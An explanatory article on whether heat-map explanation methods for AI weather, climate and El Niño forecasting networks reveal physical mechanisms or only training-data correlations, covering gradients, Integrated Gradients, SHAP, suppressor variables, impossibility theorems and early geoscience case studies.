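# Do explanations of AI climate and weather models reveal physical processes or only correlations in the training data?

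## What explanation methods compute for a climate or weather network

Neural networks now forecast the weather, predict El Niño and replace parts of physical climate models. Such a network computes its outputs using many numerical weights, which training adjusts to fit past data, and has no equations for wind or heat written into it. Nobody can identify a physical process just by inspecting the weights. Researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training to explain why the model gave an output. In climate science, the result is usually a heat map that scores each input location by its importance to a prediction.

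Climate scientists often read a heat map as evidence of a physical mechanism, meaning a process in the climate system in which changing the cause would change the effect. But a network can also forecast well from a spurious correlation, an association in the training data that does not come from the mechanism of interest and can fail under new conditions. Higgs (2026) asks whether the logic inside an AI weather model is physically sensible or "merely statistically convenient".

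In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) trained a network to predict the temperature of the eastern equatorial Pacific ten months ahead. For one extreme event, 4.45°C above the climatological average, their heat map for the depth of the warm surface layer has two prominent features, a band of positive scores along the equator and a lobe of negative scores in the southeastern Pacific. A well-established oceanographic theory accounts for the band, but its simplest version does not predict the lobe. The lobe may be a precursor of El Niño that the theory missed, an artifact of the method, or a quirk of the data.

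The El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) is an irregular warming (El Niño) and cooling (La Niña) of the tropical Pacific. It arises because the ocean and the atmosphere act on each other. In the recharge theory, changes in the wind fill and empty a store of warm water along the equator. This moves the thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and cold deep water, and sets up the next warm or cold phase. ENSO affects droughts and floods around the world. Climate scientists call this kind of link a teleconnection, but the term covers any statistical link between weather or climate in distant regions, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism, so a network that has learned a teleconnection has not necessarily learned a causal relationship.

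The data matter too. Hui and colleagues used 12,000 simulated years from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific. Networks meant for the real atmosphere mostly train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* that the quality of these networks' forecasts therefore depends partly on the physical model.

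### The kinds of model

Much of the explanation literature concerns small networks that do one prediction task. A typical one produces the forecasts on Seoul National University's web page *ENSO Forecast Using the Deep Learning*, which the university updates monthly. The network has three convolutional layers, which scan a map for local patterns. *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its inputs as maps of sea surface temperature and upper-ocean heat content for three consecutive months, and its output as a single ENSO index up to 23 months ahead. Because the observational record is short, the network trained first on simulations from 21 climate models and then on a reanalysis covering 1871 to 1973.

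A learned parameterization is a neural network that represents a small-scale process, such as convection, inside a physical climate model. Physical models solve their equations on a grid, and clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a grid cell, so modelers approximate their combined effect with a formula. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (Bracco, Brajart and colleagues, 2024) describes using machine learning either to estimate the uncertain constants in an existing formula or to learn the whole relationship from detailed simulations or observations. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, reports that physical models with learned components are still mostly experimental. The old Fortran code is hard to connect to Python networks, and the learned components sometimes become unstable or give nonsense results.

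AI weather models are much further along. Neural networks such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, trained mainly on reanalysis, forecast the global atmosphere. They predict its state a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the next input, repeating the process out to about two weeks. William Collins of the University of East Anglia told Tandon (2026), in *Experts*, that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now issues official AI forecasts alongside those from its traditional system. Gavin notes that AI models beat physical ones on some short-term measures. He also thinks that they learn correlations rather than physics, and that their predictions depend on those correlations persisting. That dependence would do little harm to a forecast a few days ahead but would make a projection for a warmer ocean much less reliable.

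### From a trained network to a heat map

The methods below treat the trained network as a function $f$ that turns a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number. In the El Niño network of Hui and colleagues, $d$ is 2,162, which covers four ocean fields at each of 540 grid points and two numbers for the time of year. An AI weather model puts out whole maps, so the researcher must first choose a single number to explain, such as the average wind speed over a region. Combining outputs in this way before computing the explanation can lose finer structure, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows in a small test system.

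The simplest explanation is the input gradient, which many papers call saliency:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient map measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. If the output is in degrees and the input is thermocline depth in meters, the score is in degrees per meter. The software that trains networks already computes derivatives, so a single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Weather forecasters have long computed the same quantity, called adjoint sensitivity, from physical models, so a physical model can provide an independent check on a gradient map.

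A gradient map describes one forecast. To get a map for the network as a whole, Gan and colleagues average the absolute value of the gradient over many input samples. The averaged map shows where the network is sensitive, but no longer shows whether warmer water in a given place raises or lowers the forecast.

Multiplying each gradient by the input itself gives a different kind of score, input times gradient:

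$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each score is an attribution, which is the input's share of the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. The input that produces the reference prediction is called the baseline. Here the baseline is zero everywhere, because the scores add up, to first order, to $f(x) - f(0)$. Climate networks usually take in departures from the average, scaled to a common size, so zero represents the average climate. An input close to its average therefore gets a score near zero, even if the network is very sensitive to it.

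Both formulas use the gradient at a single point, so they can be badly misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so input times gradient is also zero, even though $x$ is the only input and accounts for the entire rise.

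Gan and colleagues found this flatness in the ENSO network. Many of its hidden neurons were in the flat part of their activation function (the nonlinear step that a neuron applies to its input), so the gradients nearly vanished and the first map showed nothing meaningful. They added adjustable parameters before the activation functions, which restored the gradients and also improved the forecasts. Their published maps therefore describe the modified network, not the original.

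Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as the remedy. The researcher picks a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each input has moved:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps; Hui and colleagues used 1,024. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

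Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backward from the output. It takes the predicted value as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it down through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Let $z_{jk}$ be the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, which is the activation of $j$ times the weight of the connection. A common rule is

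$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the division stable. Suppose that a neuron has the value 2 because one input contributed +3 and another −1. With $\epsilon$ close to zero, and with 2 units of relevance to hand down, this rule gives the two inputs 3 and −1. A popular variant called α1β0 counts only positive contributions and gives them 2 and 0. An ocean region that was holding the forecast down would drop out of the map. For networks with the common ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero), the first rule gives nearly the same result as input times gradient, and it has the same zero baseline. The user never sees a baseline being chosen.

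SHAP borrows from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players who join a team one at a time, with the prediction as the team's payoff. The score of an input is its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when that input joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\big]$$

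Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already included, and $f_S(x)$ is the prediction when the network is given only the inputs in $S$. Most networks cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with baseline values from reference data. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent inputs, the score is $w_i$ times the deviation of $x_i$ from its average.

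The sum runs over every possible group of inputs, which is infeasible to compute for 2,162 inputs, so researchers use approximations. GradientSHAP, for instance, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. A second problem is that filling in each missing input independently produces mixtures such as an El Niño sea surface on top of a La Niña thermocline. Higgs and colleagues warn that these combinations typically never occur in the real system, and that the network's output for them may mean little.

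Integrated Gradients and SHAP both come with uniqueness proofs, but neither proof makes the resulting attribution the only defensible one. Lundberg and Lee list three reasonable properties and show that, among scores that add up to the prediction, only Shapley values have all three. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight-line method always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The two methods can still disagree. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, which could represent rain limited by the scarcer of moisture and rising air, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the limiting factor. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these answers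 is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, points out that each uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, a common type of network, that set how much information from one location or time the network uses when it updates its representation of another. A researcher can read them directly as the model runs, without computing a derivative or choosing a baseline.

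### Sensitivity and attribution on the same forecast

Hui and colleagues use a two-input example to show how far apart a gradient and an attribution can be. Suppose that $x_1$ is the anomaly in thermocline depth on the equator, $x_2$ is the anomaly in the southeastern Pacific, and the network computes

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2$$

The input $x = (1, -1)$ reduces the contrast in their El Niño map to two numbers, with 1 for a deep thermocline on the equator and $-1$ for a shallow one in the southeast. The prediction is 2.

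The gradient is $(1, -1)$ at every point, so Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's change from the baseline by its gradient. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, this gives $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the equator and $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$ for the southeast. The attribution is $(1, 1)$, which sums to 2, as completeness requires. On a heat map with red for positive and blue for negative, the gradient would show a red equator and a blue southeast, while the attribution would show both in red.

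Now change the ocean. Deepening the thermocline by $\delta$ in both places, along the direction $(1, 1)$, gives

$$f(1 + \delta,\, -1 + \delta) = (1 + \delta) - (-1 + \delta) = 2$$

for any $\delta$ at all. The forecast does not move. Following the gradient instead, with $\delta$ more on the equator and $\delta$ less in the southeast, gives $2 + 2\delta$.

Both maps are correct. The shallow southeastern thermocline added 1 to this forecast, compared with an average ocean, and deepening it would lower the forecast. But someone who took the red southeast to mean that a deeper thermocline there leads to a stronger El Niño would get the sign wrong. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) stresses that an attribution also depends on its baseline, even in a linear model. With (1, 0) as the baseline instead of (0, 0), the same forecast gets the scores $(0, 1)$.

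The gap does not close in realistic networks. Hui and colleagues took the average ocean state, added only the part of the El Niño event's anomaly that lay along a heat map's pattern, and checked how well the network's original forecast came back. A score of 1 means an exact match. On their convolutional network Integrated Gradients scored 0.035 and GradientSHAP 0.0015, while on a transformer of similar size they scored 0.67 and 0.60. This is a stricter test than these methods were built to pass, since completeness only promises that the individual scores add up. It is, however, close to what a scientist assumes when treating the colored regions as a pattern that produces El Niño. (The map with the southeastern lobe comes from a new method, which pools gradients over the whole training set. It scored 0.83 on the convolutional network.)

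Higgs and colleagues measured the same separation in a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, the standard three-equation example of chaos. Gradients were almost uncorrelated with the scores from input times gradient and relevance propagation, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to as much as 0.35. Heat maps that show only magnitudes can therefore make explanations look more alike than they are.

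### Three questions about a heat map

To infer a physical mechanism from a heat map, researchers must separately establish that the explanation is faithful (it correctly describes what the network does), that the network relies on physically relevant inputs, and that the real climate works the same way.

An explanation map that makes physical sense is weak evidence about what the network is doing, and an odd map doesn't prove that the method failed. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) argue in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that a map can make perfect sense to a scientist without reflecting what the network does, or reflect it accurately and make no sense. What looks sensible also varies from one expert to the next.

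A faithful explanation can show that a network relies on the wrong things. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Tian and colleagues (2026), who computed the gradients of GraphCast and compared them with the sensitivities of a conventional weather model. The gradients were numerically exact, so they described the network's sensitivities accurately, but those sensitivities were physically implausible. They included spurious sensitivity at the location of the perturbation, lacked the upstream structure expected from physics, and overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten.

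Researchers often check what a network needs by retraining it on part of its input. When Gan and colleagues retrained their ENSO network on only the region that their map had marked as most important, essentially the tropical Pacific, forecasts one month ahead lost almost no skill, so that region holds enough information for the forecast. But the retrained network is a new network and may not use the same information as the original. Information sufficient for a one-month forecast also need not include the causes of El Niño.

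The southeastern lobe shows how the question about the real climate can stay open even when the other two have favorable answers. Hui and colleagues nudged the Zebiak–Cane model toward their map's pattern from ten ordinary starting states. Ten months later, nine of the runs had reached an El Niño of between 4.33°C and 4.59°C, and the tenth had reached 3.16°C. The network had therefore found a pattern that can bring about El Niño in the simulated ocean. But the experiment moved the whole pattern at once, so it does not show how much the lobe contributed, and it did not test the real Pacific. Earlier research has documented uneven exchanges of warm water between the hemispheres during ENSO, which makes a southern contribution believable, but Hui and colleagues think this lobe may be specific to the Zebiak–Cane model. Because the network has only received data from the simulated ocean, testing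 this would require looking for the lobe in ocean observations or other physical models.

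## What an explanation can and cannot show in principle

A region can earn a large score on a heat map without having any connection to the thing that the network predicts. This can happen even when the network is perfect and the map describes it perfectly. Suppose that a network has to estimate $s$, the ENSO part of the temperature in the eastern tropical Pacific. Its first input, $x_1$, is the temperature there, which also contains a background warming $d$ that is independent of ENSO. Its second input, $x_2$, is the temperature of a distant region that records only the warming. With $y$ as the target,

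$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s$$

The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. The distant region therefore gets a weight as large as the Pacific's, with the opposite sign, although its temperature is uncorrelated with ENSO and has no effect on it.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it helps by removing a disturbance from another input. With an El Niño of 2°C and a warming of 1°C, the inputs are 3 and 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, and both input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero give scores of 3 and −1. A reader of the map would probably conclude that warmth in the distant region weakens El Niño. Warming that region alone would lower the network's forecast but would not affect the Pacific.

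In physical units, the suppressor can even get the larger weight. If the distant region warms a third as much as the Pacific, the best predictor is $x_1 - 3x_2$. Scaling the inputs to a common size, as is usual for climate networks, brings the weight of $x_2$ below that of $x_1$, but not to zero.

Deleting inputs to see which ones the forecast depends on will not expose the problem. If a researcher replaces $x_2$ with its average, the forecast becomes $s + d$, and its error grows by the whole variance of the warming. The test correctly shows that the forecast depends on that region.

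The example goes back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) extended it to two inputs with correlated noise and derived formulas for the scores that popular methods give. In the best predictor, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative input's weight is $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the sizes of that noise. Unless $c$ is zero, gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input) all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Many popular methods also did poorly on the simulated benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

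A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero, and all of them use the statistics of the data as well as the network. The simplest, called Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the network's output. In the ENSO example the output is $s$, so the Pacific's score is the variance of $s$ and the distant region's score is zero. But Pattern would also give a high score to any region that El Niño warms through a teleconnection, even though that warming is a consequence of El Niño and not a cause.

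In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method should give an input a nonzero score only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They regard this property as necessary but not sufficient for scientific discovery.

One can object that a faithful heat map only has to describe the network, and the network does subtract $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues answer that phrases such as "the model uses this feature" are themselves unclear. If the background warms by another degree, both inputs rise by one and the forecast does not change. The network has a large weight on the warming in order to cancel the warming's effect on the forecast. Climate scientists do the same thing when they subtract a trend before studying ENSO, and they do not conclude that the trend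 drives El Niño.

Wilming and colleagues studied a linear problem with two inputs, so their example does not establish how often this happens in climate networks. They also do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. But the example shows that a high score, a faithful map and an accurate forecast are not enough to establish even a correlation between a region and the phenomenon.

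### Interchangeable inputs

Neighboring points in the ocean have nearly the same temperature, and this creates a different problem. Let two inputs both record the signal $s$, which has variance 1, and give each its own independent noise with variance 0.01:

$$x_1 = s + e_1, \qquad x_2 = s + e_2$$

A network that puts weight $w$ on the first and $1 - w$ on the second predicts $s + w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$. The share of the variance that it explains is

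$$R^2 = 1 - 0.01\,\big[w^2 + (1-w)^2\big]$$

An equal split, $w = 0.5$, gives 0.995. Ignoring the second input, $w = 1$, gives 0.99, and $w = 2$, which puts a weight of −1 on the second input, still gives 0.95. These networks forecast almost equally well, but a map for the first would show two equally important regions, a map for the second would show a single region, and a map for the third would show two regions with opposite effects.

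Real targets also contain a part that no input can predict, which makes the difference in skill even harder to detect. If that part has variance 1, the first two figures become 0.4975 and 0.495. With a few decades of observations, nobody could tell these networks apart by their forecasts.

Where the map points therefore depends on something other than skill, such as the random starting weights or the training penalty on large weights, which has nothing to do with the ocean. A penalty on squared weights favors an equal split, since $w^2 + (1-w)^2$ is 0.5 for the equal split and 1 for a single input. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for every $w$ between 0 and 1, so it favors no particular split.

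A researcher can train several networks from different starting points and compare their maps. If the maps differ, they depend partly on the starting points. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the shared training procedure may have biased all the networks in the same way.

Another remedy is to score correlated inputs as a group. When both inputs are close to 2, input times gradient gives the pair a combined score of about 2 whatever $w$ is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even with only one group of correlated inputs, scores for single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions that group scores can. However, grouping makes the map coarser. If one of the two regions drives El Niño and the other only moves along with it, the group score cannot show which is which, and neither can the model's forecast skill, however high it is.

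### The impossibility theorems

Both problems above come from correlations in the data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result that does not depend on such correlations. It concerns the common practice of using an attribution map to infer whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the network's output.

Two networks with a single input are enough to show the difficulty. The input has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The first network computes $f(x) = x$, and the second computes $3x$ up to $x = 1$ and $4 - x$ beyond it. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual value. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between these two outputs, so every complete method gives the input a score of 2 in both networks. Yet at $x = 2$, a small increase in the input raises the first network's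 output and lowers the second's.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The question concerns an interval around the input's actual value, and the baseline has some weight outside that interval. With the average climate as the baseline, this holds for an input whose anomaly is larger than the change in question.
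- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behavior inside the interval, it must contain models that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any score and any behavior within the interval, some model in the class has both. Now suppose that a user looks at the score and decides whether the model is increasing or decreasing. Sensitivity, in the statistician's sense used only in this paragraph, is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models of one kind, and specificity is the guaranteed rate for the other. The theorem says that for every decision rule

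$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that every Integrated Gradients map is wrong. Its rates are worst cases over all the models in the class, and training may never produce the models that give those rates. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the network is nearly linear.

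Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate the objection that their theorem describes only worst cases. They consider the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for suitable baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction raised the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did clearly better than guessing on the images. None of the datasets was about climate, and climate scientists would normally interpret units larger than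 a single pixel, although the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

The theorem does not apply to gradients because they do not depend on a distant baseline. For a small enough change, the gradient always gives the right answer. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the network curves, and the gradient contains no information about that. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this limit precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that could have produced a given prediction, keep those that would also have produced the given explanation, and check whether the remaining set is less complex. They measure complexity roughly by how well the functions in the set can fit random noise. If they assume only that the function is differentiable, learning its gradient at one point does not reduce the complexity.

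The gradient becomes informative once the user knows that the network's slopes and curvature are small. If the slope is 1 and can change by at most 0.1 per degree, it stays above 0.9 for any change of less than one degree. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could report such bounds, or show that an explanation holds throughout a neighborhood rather than only at one point. Bilodeau and colleagues note that bounding the slopes alone does not make SHAP and Integrated Gradients informative. The smoothness of the ocean does not guarantee that a climate network is smooth enough, but a researcher can measure whether it is.

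Scientists can also test directly how a network responds to a change by making the change and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output never changes by more than the input does. Five randomly chosen runs would catch over 90% of the cases in which changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. Varying ten inputs together requires roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially as more inputs are added. Nobody could search all combinations of the El Niño network's 2,162 inputs, but a scientist who already has a particular pattern in mind, such as a deeper thermocline in one region, needs only a few runs to test it.

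### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP has to fill in the inputs it treats as missing, and when inputs are correlated it can do this in two ways. The interventional version draws the missing values independently of the known ones, while the observational version draws values that usually occur with the known ones. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or the world.

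When both interchangeable inputs are 2, interventional SHAP gives them scores of 2 and 0 for the network that ignores $x_2$ ($f = x_1$), which correctly describes the network. If the inputs are normally distributed, observational SHAP gives them 1.01 and 0.99, because knowing $x_2$ alone already gives an expected output of 1.98. It therefore assigns almost half the credit to a region that the network never uses.

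Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They trained a model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received observational credit even though it was not one of the model's inputs.

They then tried each version on a task that suited it. For a model of loan defaults, they had each applicant change the highest-scoring features first. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional scores, as expected, because applicants who follow these scores never change a feature that the model ignores. The second task was to find causes. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. With this model, the observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes. A model that spread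 its weights across correlated genes did about as well with interventional scores, and took seconds to fit instead of hours.

The gene experiment does not show that a climate scientist looking for mechanisms should use the observational version. In that experiment the response was a function of the genes, so no gene could be a consequence of the response. Climate inputs, however, can include consequences of the event being predicted. By the time a network receives its maps, the ocean and atmosphere have been acting on each other for months, and many regions carry traces of an El Niño that is already developing. Observational scores would give credit to these regions too.

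The observational version does not remove suppressors either. In the first example, with an El Niño of 2°C, a warming of 1°C, and equal variances for the two, it gives the Pacific a score of 1.75 and the distant region a score of 0.25. The distant region's score is now positive, although raising that input would lower the forecast.

### Does it matter that the network is opaque?

Some researchers conclude from such problems that science needs models that people can understand from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build such models rather than explain black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practice. In Rudin's view, many explanation methods only summarize how predictions vary with the inputs and are not faithful to the original model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes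 the same case with an environmental example. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, and the public could not inspect how that model reached its results.

An interpretable model is its own explanation, which settles the question of faithfulness but not the others. Although the predictor $x_1 - x_2$ is about as interpretable as a model can be, a reader can still mistake the distant region for a cause of El Niño. Haufe and colleagues make this point about interpretable models in general, arguing that the weights of even the simplest model have no clear meaning until one knows how the inputs depend on each other. They accept that a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate.

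In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) take physical climate models as their standard and distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing that a model performs well on a test. Statistical understanding, which heat maps provide, is being able to relate the model's outputs to its inputs. Component-level understanding is being able to name the part of the model that makes it succeed or fail.

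Climate modelers regularly achieve the last of these. In the 1990s, several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction in part of the Southern Hemisphere. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the models' clouds were the cause. When they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed ones, the implied heat transport changed to the correct direction, toward the pole.

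O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a similar case, an AI weather model that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the instability to the model's architecture, where a mathematical step called a Fourier transform treated the globe as a flat, repeating grid. A heat map of the inputs would probably not have located this fault. The developers replaced the transform with a version suited to a sphere, and the new model ran stably for up to a year.

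This is a good argument for understanding components, but it mostly concerns why a model behaves as it does. When modelers trace a result to a physical model's cloud scheme, they already know which process the scheme is meant to represent. A layer in a neural network has no known physical meaning unless someone designed it to have one or established one by experiment. O'Loughlin and colleagues also concede that physical models are only partly modular, because their components interact, and that some overall properties are hard to explain this way.

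In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that the emphasis on opacity is misplaced. Sullivan compares three equally opaque neural networks. The first recognizes skin cancer from photographs, and extensive medical evidence already links a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can add to understanding. The second predicts diseases from patients' records, but seems to rely partly on proxies such as a doctor's earlier decision to order a test. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces and has the weakest outside support.

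The El Niño map from the previous section shows the same contrast. The recharge theory supports the band along the equator, while the southeastern lobe has much less theoretical support. The same network and method produced both, so the network's opacity cannot explain the difference.

Sullivan's argument does require some knowledge of the network, because nobody can collect evidence for a link without knowing which relationship the network has learned. Sullivan relies on saliency maps to supply that knowledge in outline, for instance to reveal that an image classifier recognizes wolves by the snow behind them. The suppressor example shows how this can go wrong, since a map may highlight a region because the network uses it as a proxy or because the network subtracts it, and the colors alone do not distinguish the two. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning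 models*, Sullivan gives transparency a larger role, arguing that when mistakes would have serious consequences, a model needs both more outside validation and more transparency.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, accepts that something is missing but describes it differently. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan treats machine-learning models as highly idealized toy models, which show how a phenomenon could come about. Jensen replies that a trained model differs from a toy model because it is grounded in data from the start. The causal mechanism behind the dependencies it has found remains unknown. This seems to describe a climate network better. A network that predicts ENSO well on unseen observations has a link to the real Pacific, but its users may still not know why the link holds.

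Defenders of heat maps can accept all of this and say that a map is only meant to suggest hypotheses. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, hope that scientists will learn new mechanisms from networks that outperform them, but warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need to be validated themselves. Defenders can also argue that a wrong suggestion does little harm, because the next step is to test it. A scientist who suspected that the distant region in the first example affects El Niño could warm that region in a physical climate model and would see no change in El Niño.

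The defense is reasonable, but it means a map has to suggest better candidates than a simpler method would, because testing them takes time. A plain correlation map would never have suggested the distant region. In other cases, the network has the advantage. If $y = x_1 x_2$, where the two inputs are independent and average zero, neither input is correlated with $y$, and a correlation map is blank. A network can learn the product, and its gradients will show that both inputs matter. Heat maps are therefore most useful for relationships that depend on combinations of inputs, but scientists are least likely to have independent expectations about these relationships to compare with the map.

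How much this matters depends on how people use the predictions. Schneider (2026), in *Headlines and inside stories*, observes that people can trust a black-box weather model because they can check its forecasts every day. But cities have to build drains now using projections of extreme rainfall that no one can verify for decades. For such predictions, Schneider wants a causal chain from assumptions to outcome whose links scientists can test one at a time. A heat map connects the two ends of that chain without showing the links between them. Seasonal forecasts of El Niño fall between these cases. Scientists can check each forecast within about a year, but very strong El Niños are so rare that decades of checking would cover only a handful of them.

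## Case studies in which explanations matched known physics

Around 2019, climate scientists began to argue that trained networks could provide physical knowledge as well as forecasts. They first tested explanation methods on phenomena they already understood, reasoning that if a method recovered the known answer, they could also trust it where nobody knew the answer.

### Hail, El Niño and seasonal temperature

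In an early study, *Interpretable deep learning for spatial analysis of severe hailstorms*, Gagne, Haupt and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to estimate the probability that a storm would produce hail more than 25 mm across. The training storms came from a high-resolution weather model's simulations of May and early June 2016. The network used maps of the temperature, moisture and wind around each storm, and it outperformed logistic regressions. To explain the network, the researchers used backward optimization, which starts with a blank map and adjusts it step by step, with the network's weights fixed, to maximize the network's confidence in a chosen answer.

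The resulting storms had air that cooled quickly with height and winds that favored wide updrafts, both of which meteorologists already associated with large hail. The network also picked out familiar storm shapes. Water Environment Federation's *Facial Recognition AI Sizes Up Hailstorms Before They Happen* (2020) describes one, a circular storm revolving around a low-pressure center. But the hail was also simulated, with its size computed by a formula in the weather model, so the match concerns the model's version of hail. The team planned to continue with real storms and radar estimates.

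Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, proposed that the explanation could be the main scientific result and the forecast only a means to it. As far as they knew, nobody had yet applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a geoscience problem. Their first network, which had two hidden layers of eight neurons each, classified monthly maps of sea surface temperature anomalies as El Niño or La Niña. They trained it on data from 1880 to 1990, tested it on later years, and left out months when ENSO was close to neutral.

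The network built by Toms and colleagues classified all 168 test maps correctly. Its heat maps concentrated on the tropical Pacific, and the highest scores shifted between the central and eastern Pacific, matching the two known types of El Niño. Backward optimization produced a map much like the average El Niño. A linear method was right 81.5% of the time, and Toms and colleagues concluded that nonlinearity was important for describing the spatial structure of ENSO.

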